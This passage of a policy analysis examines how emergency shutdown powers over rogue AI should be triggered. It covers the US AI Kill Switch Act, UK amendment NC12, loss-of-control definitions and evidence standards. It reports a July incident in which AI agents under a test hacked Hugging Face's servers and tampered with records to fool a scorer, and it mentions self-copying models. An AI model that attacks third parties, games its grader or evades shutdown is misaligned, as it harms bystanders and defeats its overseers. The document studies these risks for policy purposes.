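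The simplest fix is to let the Secretary order any person who is able to stop or isolate the system, such as a cloud host or network provider. The government would still be issuing an order rather than acting directly, because the host would use its own controls on its own equipment. This would handle the easiest version of the copied-model case, in which the host is in the United States and can be reached. It would also burden companies that had nothing to do with building the model, so they need the same route of appeal and probably some protection from lawsuits by the customers they cut off.

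No such clause can reach a host abroad. Computer Weekly quotes a commentator named Marlin who says the bill "controls providers, not crime", since no American order can reach criminals running open or foreign copies. Cutting the electricity is not a dependable alternative at home either. According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly today. They would first have to find the machines, and in two recent cases on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. That criticism largely applies to the AI Kill Switch Act when a system is no longer under its developer's control.

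### The exclusion for testing

Both the list of covered incidents and the definition of a loss-of-control scenario apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion for testing is reasonable, because a laboratory that risked a shutdown order every time it found dangerous behaviour would have a strong motive to stop looking for it.

But every model in the July incident was taking a test, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during that test. On a plain reading, the whole incident was structured testing, so the Secretary could not have issued an order even after learning everything that had happened. The same reading would exempt the UK AI Security Institute's agents and the agents that went after a real company because Irregular had misconfigured an exercise.

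The contrary reading relies on the definition of red-teaming, which must take place "in a controlled environment". On this reading, the agents had left that environment once they were running commands on another company's production servers, so their conduct was no longer red-teaming. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't deal with the phrase "other structured testing", which the draft neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. A company's lawyers would say that a failed red-teaming exercise is still some other kind of structured test.

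Officials could answer that courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, so "other structured testing" could mean testing of a similar kind in a similarly controlled setting. Officials could also read "outside of" as referring to place instead of time. The agents hacked Hugging Face during the test, but Hugging Face's servers were not part of it.

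The sponsors plainly favour the reading that covers the incident, since they describe the break-in in their July statement and promise that the bill addresses it. A court would probably give that limited weight, because a sponsor's press release is not the statute. Whoever wrote the exclusion also cannot have had this incident in mind, because the draft is from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI named its models as the source.

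The contrary reading is better on balance, since it is hard to believe Congress would want to exempt an attack on strangers because it began as a test. But an official deciding within hours should not have to settle the meaning of the word "other". It would be better to end the exclusion when a system acts on equipment whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test. Real red-teaming would still be excluded, and a victim can usually say at once whether it agreed.

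Even without the exclusion, the rest of the definition would not easily fit the July incident. Nobody died, and no public estimate puts the damage near $100 million. The agents did tamper with records, but mainly to fool a scorer, which is not obviously "a monitoring or shutdown mechanism". The remaining criterion is an unintended goal. OpenAI first described the agents as seeking the exam's answers, which is arguably what the company had set them to do, though by means it had not intended. Trying to trick the scorer is a stronger example of an unintended goal, but no outsider could have established in July that the agents were doing this.

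### How other texts define loss of control

The AI Kill Switch Act's definition probably derives from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced as S. 2938 in September 2025. The Senate bill covers systems that alter "operational rules or safety constraints without authorization" and systems that subvert "oversight or shutdown mechanisms". The House draft uses almost the same phrases.

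The Senate bill, though, covers much more conduct. An AI system is in a loss-of-control scenario if it does any one of seven things, including behaving contrary to its instructions, deviating from its operators' rules, operating beyond its intended scope, or pursuing goals different from those intended. Only the seventh, behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity", requires harm. A chatbot would therefore meet the definition by writing 300 words when told to write 200. The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving the system's designers or operators, and counts attempts as incidents too.

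Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, and developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part. Testers would use the bill's definitions to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave. They have good reason to record small deviations and failed attempts, since these may be early signs of more serious misbehaviour. The definitions were not written as the trigger for a shutdown and would be absurd if used as one.

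California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. It does not define "loss of control", but it makes one reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Its separate category for models that deceive their developers requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk, which the statute sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. That category also has an exclusion for testing, but it is narrower than the House draft's. It applies to evaluations designed to elicit the deception in question, so a hacking exam would not automatically qualify.

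New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's definitions but shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The version legislators first passed in 2025 covered a model that autonomously did something no user had requested, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That test comes close to what people usually mean by a rogue system, but it would have been hard to apply to agents, which routinely take hundreds of steps that nobody individually requested.

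Two official documents define loss of control by what people can no longer do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act, describes the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes systems operating outside anyone's control, with no ready way to regain it. By that standard, the July incident was probably not a loss of control.

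| Text | What its test mainly rests on | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The system's goals, with alternatives based on conduct and harm | Company reports and shutdown orders |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Departure from what designers or operators intended or authorised | Federal testing programme |
| California's SB 53 | Harm, with one category based on deceptive conduct | Company reports to the state |
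| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California | Company reports to the state |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether people can still direct or stop the model | Developers' risk assessments |
| International AI Safety Report | Whether anyone is in control, and can regain it | Scientific description |

Only the AI Kill Switch Act uses its definition to trigger an emergency power of compulsion, and it uses the same definition to decide what companies must report. An overly broad reporting duty makes companies fill in some unnecessary forms and gives the government a little more information than it needs, but an overly broad emergency power lets the government cut customers off from a service that was working properly. A company deciding whether to report can also reasonably be expected to judge what goal a system was pursuing, because it has the model's transcripts, its instructions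 and the engineers who wrote them. An official facing an unknown attacker has none of these. Congress could keep the broad definition for reports and write a narrower one for emergency orders.

### What an outsider can observe in time

A goal-based test addresses what people fear about rogue AI, which is a system working towards ends that nobody chose, and it could in principle catch such a system before it did any damage. But goals are the hardest thing for an outsider to establish. Courts routinely infer people's intentions from their behaviour, but they do so over months, with witnesses, and with a fairly good understanding of human motives. A goal-based test also misses agents that do harm while faithfully pursuing the task they were given, as the AI Security Institute's agents did.

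Conduct is easier to verify, provided that someone outside the developer can see it. Hugging Face could tell from its logs within days that an autonomous system had attacked it. Copying files to a new server, running commands on someone's machine and scanning a network all leave traces with the victim or a network operator. But much of the conduct in the AI Kill Switch Act, such as a model altering its own safety restrictions or hiding from its developer's monitor, leaves evidence inside the company, where the government will see it only if the company looks for it and reports it. The other weakness of a conduct test is that an authorised penetration test looks the same as an attack.

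Asking about authorisation solves that last problem, but it matters whose permission the law refers to. The House draft refers to the developer's or operator's permission for what the model does. To check that, an official must first identify the developer and operator, which took days in July. The permission of the person whose computer the system has entered is much easier to check, because that person is usually the one complaining. American hacking law already works this way, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 depends largely on whether someone accessed a computer "without authorization". Lieu's office makes the comparison in the opinion piece *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), writing of the agents' use of exposed logins that "if a human had done the same thing, it would be a felony".

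A test based on the computer owner's permission also has gaps. A copied model that pays for its servers has a kind of permission from the host, even if it lied about who was renting them. The German wiki was open to public editing, so it is debatable whether the agents needed anyone's consent before their edits became a nuisance. And a system might do great damage through channels open to everybody, for instance by placing ruinous trades through an ordinary brokerage account.

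Harm is the most familiar ground for coercion and the hardest for an official to invent. Requiring 10 deaths would make casual or political use of the power very difficult, but it would also prevent the government from acting until those people had died. Economic damage has a further drawback, because $100 million of losses from a cyberattack can't be added up quickly, and victims have reasons both to exaggerate their losses and to keep quiet about them. Harm is more useful for deciding how severe an order may be than for deciding whether officials may act.

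The most workable trigger for a temporary hold would therefore rest mainly on visible conduct on other people's equipment without their permission. The official would also need some sign that an AI system is carrying it out, and should have to show that nobody entitled to direct the system has been found who can and will stop it promptly. Under that last condition, the UK institute would handle its own incident, and OpenAI could end its own tests once told that they were attacking third parties. The investigation can establish later what the system was trying to achieve.

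Critics could object that this definition describes ordinary hacking with the word "AI" added. That overlap is acceptable for a first hold, as it was with the stolen model, but it means the authority depends heavily on the finding that an AI system is involved. Hugging Face could make that finding about its intruder, partly because the company knows AI agents well, but a regional hospital looking at the same logs might not be able to.

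## Choosing between a narrow and a broad class of threats

A drafter who has settled on a conduct test still has to define the threat class, which is the set of AI systems and events the test applies to. A narrow class might contain only models that cost more than $100 million to develop and have copied themselves onto other people's servers. A broad one might contain any AI system that endangers the public.

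Under the narrow version, officials could not act against a hospital's scheduling agent, however odd its behaviour looked. But they also could not act against a cheap model that had copied itself, or an expensive model that did something equally dangerous which the drafter had not foreseen. The broad version would cover both models, but officials might then act against the hospital's agent by mistake.

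A broader class leads to more mistakes even when officials are equally careful. Suppose they wrongly act against one legitimate system in 10,000 each year. They would make one mistake every 200 years if the class contained 50 frontier models, and 100 a year if it contained a million business agents. These numbers are invented, and a single missed attack on a power grid could do more harm than 100 mistaken two-day holds, so the calculation does not settle the choice. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, which a broad class makes easier because a minister with a grudge against a company can find a pretext more easily.

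### Thresholds, lists and general clauses

Two of the four main devices for setting breadth are numerical thresholds and closed lists. A numerical threshold, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million development cost, is easy to check with access to the developer's accounts. A closed list covers only what it names. The Commerce Department's June order was in effect a closed list of two Anthropic models, and it did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5 even though, according to R Street, the same jailbreak worked on it.

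A general clause, such as "any system that poses a comparable risk", can cover threats the drafter never imagined, but nobody knows its exact limits until a court has ruled on them. The remaining option is a list that an agency or minister may update. Such a list can keep pace with events if someone outside the agency checks the additions.

Laws often combine a numerical threshold with a power to cover cases below it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but the European Commission can also designate smaller models and change the threshold. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, regulates data centres above a certain electrical load. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes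 a proposal from Baroness Kidron to add smaller data centres if the regulator thinks an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. It also includes a proposal from Baroness Neville-Jones to define an "incident" as an event "likely to have" an adverse effect, where the bill had "capable of having". Almost any computer fault is capable of doing harm, so her wording would exclude many events.

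The government's own amendments to the bill include a list that ministers can update. The amendments would let a minister, on national security grounds, order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's products. The minister could give these orders only to companies, or kinds of company, named in regulations that both Houses of Parliament had approved. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect immediately, but would lapse after 28 days, not counting longer recesses, unless both Houses approved them. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the minister could then make new regulations, so a determined government could keep an unapproved list in force for some time.

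### How a cost threshold goes out of date

Training cost can serve as a threshold because it roughly tracks how capable a model is, but the same capability keeps getting cheaper as chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers including several from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that better methods alone had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs $100 million of computing today would need about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two. At either price, the model would fall below the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold while being just as dangerous.

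Prices have recently been falling faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure measures the cost of running models, so it does not translate directly into training costs. If training costs did fall as quickly, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost less than $8 million within a year.

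A fixed threshold can also cover too much. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train and might still qualify, although much cheaper models now outperform it. The AI Kill Switch Act would help by having officials revise its numbers every year, and an expiry date would at least force Congress to review them. But yearly revisions could still lag behind falling training costs, and a thief can run a stolen model without paying to train it. A cost threshold is better suited to deciding which companies must prepare for an emergency, for instance by building shutdown controls, than to deciding which systems officials may stop during one.

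### Britain's last-resort amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a much broader class in amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with him on it, and 11 MPs from several parties supported it. The amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior minister, the power to order the shutdown of an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" or of the whole data centre.

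The power would be available in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- there is a security or operational compromise of one or more of the network and information systems that the bill protects
- an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused the compromise or contributed to it, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means"
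- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk

A risk is catastrophic if it has a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to any of three harms: large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant degradation of Britain's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The harm must therefore be large, but its probability can be fairly low.

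The amendment also sets out how a shutdown would work, which many proposals neglect. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, maintain a secure line to the minister and take part in regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Breaking these rules would be a criminal offence. Regulations could let officials close the premises, turn systems off or take any other action necessary to control the risk if they reasonably believed that an operator was committing the offence or might be about to.

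This last provision would allow direct action but, read literally, only if the operator has broken a rule or is about to. If an operator followed every rule and still couldn't stop the system, officials might have no power to step in. Operators subjected to direct action could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. The minister would have to report any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

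### What the amendment would cover and what it would miss

The words "non-autonomous means" cover AI systems that are doing what a person told them to do. Suppose criminals use a popular chatbot to write malware that disables hospital networks across the country. The chatbot contributed to the compromise, so the minister could shut it down for everyone. The minister could also close the data centre it runs in, which would shut down all the computers that unrelated businesses keep there.

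Supporters want the amendment to cover human misuse. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, as saying that it would help when people maliciously use British data centres for cyberattacks. As with the stolen model, early doubt about whether a person is directing an attack justifies a brief hold on the machines involved. The same doubt is a much weaker reason to close a data centre full of other people's computers, but the amendment sets the same trigger for both.

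Despite its breadth, the amendment would miss some of the cases people most associate with rogue AI. It defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to those who provide essential services. That definition excludes a model that a laboratory is still testing in-house. It probably also excludes a model that has copied itself onto servers rented under a false name, since nobody is offering it to the public. If the copy came from a commercial model, officials could argue that the same system was publicly available elsewhere, but they would be relying on a strained reading during an emergency.

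Closing the whole data centre would not solve this problem, because the definition of an emergency also requires an AI system that is "used or deployed". The amendment could therefore let a minister switch off a popular chatbot that criminals had misused, but not an ownerless copy that was attacking hospitals from the same data centre.

The emergency must also involve a computer network that has already been compromised. A model that helped someone make a dangerous pathogen would fall outside the class unless it also compromised a network. So would a model that was about to attack but had not yet done so. Miotti said the power would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, but developing such a model is neither a network compromise nor deployment to the public.

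ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could become the first law to define superintelligence. But the term appears only in a list of subjects for six-monthly reports to Parliament, so it doesn't affect the trigger. Deleting the definition of "used or deployed" would fix the biggest gap and would be a much smaller change than adding a theory of superintelligence.

### The government's answer

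The bill went to the House of Lords on 17 June without Sobel's amendment, and peers took up the idea in early September. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, reports that they wanted a "vital safety net". Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports that they asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems and protect national security. The article's headline comes from the view that the other half of the problem is British firms' reliance on foreign technology.

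The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). The difficulty is real, because Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and closing a British data centre would not stop a developer from running the same model elsewhere. A shutdown could leave British customers without a service while the attack continued from abroad.

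But Sobel's amendment would not turn AI off in general. Its supporters had argued since the spring for a power over machines in Britain, and Miotti argued that a country is not sovereign over AI "if it can't pull the plug" when threats arise on its own soil. That answers the Cabinet Office's objection when the dangerous system is running only in a British data centre, but the Cabinet Office has the stronger argument when copies are running in several countries.

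The government is also more willing to grant broad powers than its rejection suggests. The supplier orders it had proposed in August require neither an incident nor a catastrophic risk. The minister need only consider that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from the use of a supplier's products, and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The supplier can be anywhere in the world, and an order can require a company to disable products it has already installed. These conditions do not appear to exclude AI developers, so a minister could probably use the orders to make hospitals and energy companies disconnect a model.

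*UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes the proposed powers as an adaptation of those Britain used against Huawei equipment in its 5G networks, with some of the transparency safeguards removed. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. The orders would protect essential services from a dangerous model but would not stop the model itself. The proposal still shows that the government will accept a very broad class of threats when the power is over British customers.

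On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said that government must be able to establish quickly what has gone wrong and "contain the risks". He also said that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with loss of control, including the reporting of near misses. He did not say what legal power officials would use to contain the risks.

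A government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that later regulations and consultation with industry will settle the details. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. She argues that an AI developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" simply because an energy company or data centre uses its model.

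Smith also cites research on the possible drawbacks of such breadth, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She attributes this to regulatory friction, though companies also have commercial reasons to launch at home first. Neither account of the amendment mentions an emergency shutdown power, so the government seems to have chosen a broad class for inspection and testing while leaving shutdown undecided. The bill still had not passed at the end of November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

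### Lists and look-alikes in American drug law

For 40 years, American drug law has combined lists, an emergency procedure for adding to them and a general clause. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists banned and restricted drugs in five schedules. Underground chemists responded by slightly altering listed drugs to make unlisted ones with much the same effect. Congress then let the Attorney General add a substance temporarily to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General must give 30 days' notice, and the listing can now last two years, with a possible one-year extension. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

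Congress added the general clause in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act, which treats certain unlisted substances as banned drugs if they are intended for human consumption. Most courts read the Act to require that the substance have a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest schedules. It must also have a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.

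Chemists have no agreed measure of similarity between molecules. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the federal law on drug analogues too vague to apply to one drug, partly because scientists could not agree on whether its structure was similar enough to that of a banned drug. *McFadden v. United States* (2015) involved a man who had sold "bath salts" containing unlisted stimulants. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove either that the defendant knew the substance was legally controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was, even if he did not know its legal status. McFadden had argued that the law would be unconstitutionally vague without a stricter requirement, but the Court replied that a knowledge requirement reduces that problem.

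A similar clause for AI might cover "any system substantially similar to a listed model", but it would be a poor trigger for an emergency. An official would have to judge similarity within hours, while expert witnesses in a drug case can argue about a molecule for months before a jury decides. The knowledge requirement would help little, since a hold is meant to stop a machine and there may be no defendant whose knowledge matters. Structural similarity is also less informative for AI models than for drugs, because two models with nearly the same design can behave very differently after further training.

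The law on fentanyl is a better example to follow. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a family of substances, defined by specific changes to the fentanyl molecule, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. An AI statute could likewise cover a listed model together with its copies and modified versions. That would have been useful after the July incident, when OpenAI found a forgotten member of the research model's family still running. Investigators can often establish that one model descends from another by comparing their weights, if they have access to both.

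### How "associated forces" entered the law of war

Narrow wording does not guarantee a narrow power. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed the Authorization for Use of Military Force. It allows force against the nations, organisations or people that the president determines "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or harboured those responsible. Congress deliberately left out a provision in the White House's first draft that would also have allowed force to "deter and pre-empt" any future terrorism or aggression against the United States.

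The Authorization does not contain the words "associated forces". The executive branch used the term in its rules for Guantánamo detainees in 2004 and in court filings in 2009, reasoning that the law of war lets a country fight groups that join its enemy. By 2012 the Defense Department's top lawyer defined an associated force as an organised, armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was fighting the United States or its coalition partners. The government has used the Authorization against groups such as al-Shabaab in Somalia, which had no part in the 2001 attacks.

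In 2014 the Obama administration applied the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force to the Islamic State, which had publicly split from al-Qaeda months earlier. The administration argued that the group was the former Iraqi branch of al-Qaeda under a new name. When an army captain challenged this interpretation, a federal judge dismissed his case without deciding whether the law covered the group.

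Defenders of the interpretation reasonably argue that armed groups split, merge and rename themselves, so a law limited to the exact organisations of 2001 would have been easy to evade. Congress also used the phrase in a 2011 detention law and continued to fund the campaigns. Rogue AI systems could change even faster than armed groups, since a copied model can be modified and renamed in minutes.

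Anyone prosecuted under the Analogue Act gets a trial, so courts have tested the phrase "substantially similar" many times. The executive, by contrast, has mostly interpreted the Authorization for itself, and few people who objected could get a court to rule on it. A power to act against AI systems would resemble the Authorization if officials could quietly decide that a new kind of system was "associated" with one already covered. A drafter can reduce this risk by requiring officials to publish each new interpretation promptly and letting the people whose systems they stop challenge it.

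### A broad class for holds and a narrow one for shutdowns

A legislature can use different classes for different measures. It could accept a broad class for a temporary hold, because the harm from a mistaken hold is limited and reversible, and require a narrow class for a long shutdown or for destroying a system. Officials will also know more by the time they consider these more severe measures.

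| Measure | Systems and events covered | How the class can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Short hold on particular machines or accounts | Any AI system acting on other people's equipment without permission, whatever it cost to train | No additions needed, since the class is already general |
| Longer shutdown, or closing a whole data centre | Listed conduct only, such as copying itself without permission or attacking essential services | Officials may add to the list, but additions lapse unless the legislature approves them |
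| Destroying copies of a model | Systems already under a longer shutdown whose stored copies remain dangerous | Only by a new law |

Closing a whole data centre belongs in the second row, however short the closure, because it would affect so many bystanders. A minister using Sobel's amendment could close one without first trying a lesser measure, but this would be rare because the minister would have to show a catastrophic risk.

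The main weakness of the tiered approach is that even a short hold can do serious harm. Two days without a price-comparison agent is a nuisance, but a hospital that relies on a model to read scans could have patients at risk within the hour. The broad tier should therefore let officials isolate only the machines or accounts involved in the attack, rather than the model everywhere it runs. Officials might also impose one short hold after another until they amounted to a shutdown, so the law would have to forbid a second hold on the same facts.

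The opposite problem would arise if officials stopped something new and dangerous under the broad class, then had to release it when the hold ended because it was not on the narrow list. An urgent addition to the list, lapsing after 28 days as in Britain's supplier amendments, would give the legislature time to decide. The minister should not be able to renew the addition alone, though the British version seems to allow this.

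Officials can nearly always wait to destroy a rogue model, because a model stored on a disconnected drive does nothing and investigators need it to work out what happened. The AI Kill Switch Act sensibly requires companies to preserve a model's weights after a shutdown. The exception might be a copy on a machine that officials can reach only remotely and cannot disconnect, because deleting it could be the only way to stop it. Even then, officials should have to save a copy first if they can.

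## Choosing how much evidence is needed before acting

An official deciding whether to stop an AI system will rarely be certain that it is rogue. On 16 July, Hugging Face's logs showed that AI agents had broken into its servers, but a criminal gang might have been running the agents. The law therefore has to specify how strong the evidence must be before the official may act.

Work on AI emergencies has mostly left open how much evidence should be required before acting. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggested that the US government write "red-lines" or "triggers" into its emergency plans. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Other areas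 of law have dealt with the same problem for decades, and a drafter can borrow their standards.

### From suspicion to clear and convincing evidence

American courts mostly refuse to turn standards of evidence into percentages. Only "more likely than not" has an obvious equivalent, which is anything over 50%.

| Standard | Rough meaning | Familiar use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to a problem, not just a hunch | Stopping someone briefly in the street |
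| Reason to believe | Unsettled: at least suspicion, at most about the same as probable cause | Detaining food |
| Probable cause | A fair probability, which can be below 50% | Arrests and search warrants |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital |
| "Determines", with nothing added | As sure as the official thinks necessary | The AI Kill Switch Act |

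Hugging Face's logs would probably have given an official reasonable suspicion, and perhaps probable cause, that an AI system was attacking with no lawful operator in control. They would not have been clear and convincing evidence, because nobody had yet ruled out that a human was directing the attack.

"Reason to believe" is the least settled phrase. Police with an arrest warrant may enter a suspect's home if they have reason to believe the suspect is inside, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that means less than probable cause. A drafter who uses the phrase for AI systems should define it.

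The AI Kill Switch Act, in the draft before the U.S. Congress, requires a Secretary to determine that a covered incident has occurred before issuing an order, but it doesn't say how sure the Secretary must be. A Secretary who is 20% sure and one who is 90% sure could both sign the determination. This wording is reasonable to the extent that agencies "determine" things all the time and judges can strike down a decision that has no evidence behind it. But in an emergency, judges would review the order only after the shutdown, and they would need a standard to apply. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint about the June order to Anthropic as enormous power without a framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. The draft would give that power a firmer legal basis but leave the standard of evidence almost as vague.

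### Honest belief and reasonable grounds

The wording also affects whether a court can check the official's judgement. Under a subjective test, such as "if the Secretary believes", an honest belief is enough, however poor the reasons for it. If the test is objective, such as "if there are reasonable grounds to believe", a court can ask whether a sensible person could have reached the same conclusion from the same information.

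Courts under pressure have sometimes blurred the difference between having reasonable cause and thinking one has it. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942), a man whom the British government had detained without trial challenged a wartime regulation that required the Home Secretary to have "reasonable cause to believe" that he had hostile associations. Most of the judges held that it was enough for the Home Secretary to think he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented, and British judges have since accepted his view. In the United States, *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned a law that let the director of the CIA dismiss staff whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable. The Supreme Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing a dismissal, though they could still hear constitutional claims.

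Under an objective test, a court can judge a decision by what the official knew at the time, so a reasonable mistake is still lawful. This addresses a fear that might lead officials to prefer a subjective test, that a judge will use hindsight to second-guess a decision they made in an hour. Officials should have to write down their grounds when they act, however briefly, because otherwise government lawyers can assemble better ones later.

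Adding the word "reasonably" would fix the AI Kill Switch Act. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs spying on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States, has an emergency clause, in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, that requires the Attorney General to have "reasonably" determined the facts.

### What the official has to believe

A drafter must also decide whether the official has to believe that the system is rogue, that harm is imminent, or both.

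If officials only had to believe that a system was rogue, they could stop the bankrupt shop's agent that is still harmlessly updating a price list. Belief in imminent harm alone would let them stop a popular model with a dangerous fault that its developer could still repair. Requiring both beliefs avoids these mistakes, but a forecast of imminent harm is hard to support. In one scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a laboratory's safety team fears that its new model will soon be able to hack its way out of the company's network. The model generally behaves like a helpful assistant, and the team doesn't think it could tell if the model were lying. An official would have good reason to think this model is dangerous, but little idea whether or when it would act.

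Each requirement added to the trigger makes it less likely that the official is right about all of them. Someone who is 70% sure of each of three unrelated facts is only 34% sure that all three are true. A statute should therefore make clear whether its standard applies to each fact separately or to all of them together.

Predictive words such as "likely" can weaken a standard that looks strict. Suppose a law requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that a system is "likely" to cause deaths. If a court accepts 40% as reasonable grounds and 50% as likely, the chance of deaths could be as low as 20% (40% of 50%). Alex Sobel's amendment NC12 combines "reasonable grounds to believe" with "reasonable likelihood" in this way.

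A trigger based on conduct requires less forecasting, because the system has already entered someone else's computer. It also lets the drafter set a different standard for each fact. Victims can usually confirm within minutes that they did not authorise the access, so the law can require something close to proof of that. Officials will find it harder to establish in the first hours whether an AI system is responsible, so reasonable grounds should be enough. Nobody can prove that a system has no owner willing to stop it, so the official should only have to make a reasonable effort to find one.

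### The FDA's lower standard for detaining food

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has held its emergency power to detain food under two standards of evidence. From 2002, an officer had to find "credible evidence or information" that the food posed a threat of death or serious harm to health. Since 3 July 2011, the FDA has needed only "reason to believe" that the food is adulterated or misbranded, according to its *Criteria Used To Order Administrative Detention of Food* (2011).

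Congress had lowered the standard of evidence and, at the same time, dropped the requirement that the official believe anybody was in serious danger. The second change probably mattered more, because food can be misbranded without being harmful.

The FDA had never used its power to detain food under the old standard. It expected to use it more under the new "reason to believe" standard, including where serious harm was only a remote possibility, and put the maximum at 195 detentions a year. Several commenters asked what "reason to believe" meant. Others wanted the FDA to detain only seriously dangerous food, or to let only three senior officials authorise a detention. The FDA declined all these requests in *Criteria Used To Order Administrative Detention of Food* (2013), replying that whether it had reason to believe something would depend on the facts of each case.

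By October 2011 the FDA had gone to court to seize food that it had first detained under the new standard. Carvajal's *In a First, FDA Seizes Administratively Detained Food* (2011) noted that the case concerned allegedly insanitary storage and that the evidence might not have been enough under the old standard. But the hundreds of detentions that the FDA had thought possible did not follow. *Challenges Remain in FDA's Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities*, a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covered 1,535 inspections that found significant violations from fiscal year 2011 to 2015. The FDA ordered detention in only five instances. It usually sent a warning letter or held a meeting, and 22% of the time it did nothing.

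When the FDA did order detention, the order came an average of 0.2 months (about six days) after the inspection, compared with 8.9 months for court injunctions, according to Food Safety News' *OIG says FDA needs to boost efficiency to meet federal law*.

This record slightly eases the worry that a low standard leads to constant use. But a power over AI systems might not be used as sparingly, because the FDA could often persuade a company to recall its food and had no obvious political reason to single out a particular company. The record also suggests that weaker wording does not by itself make a hesitant agency act, since the inspector general criticized the FDA for doing too little.

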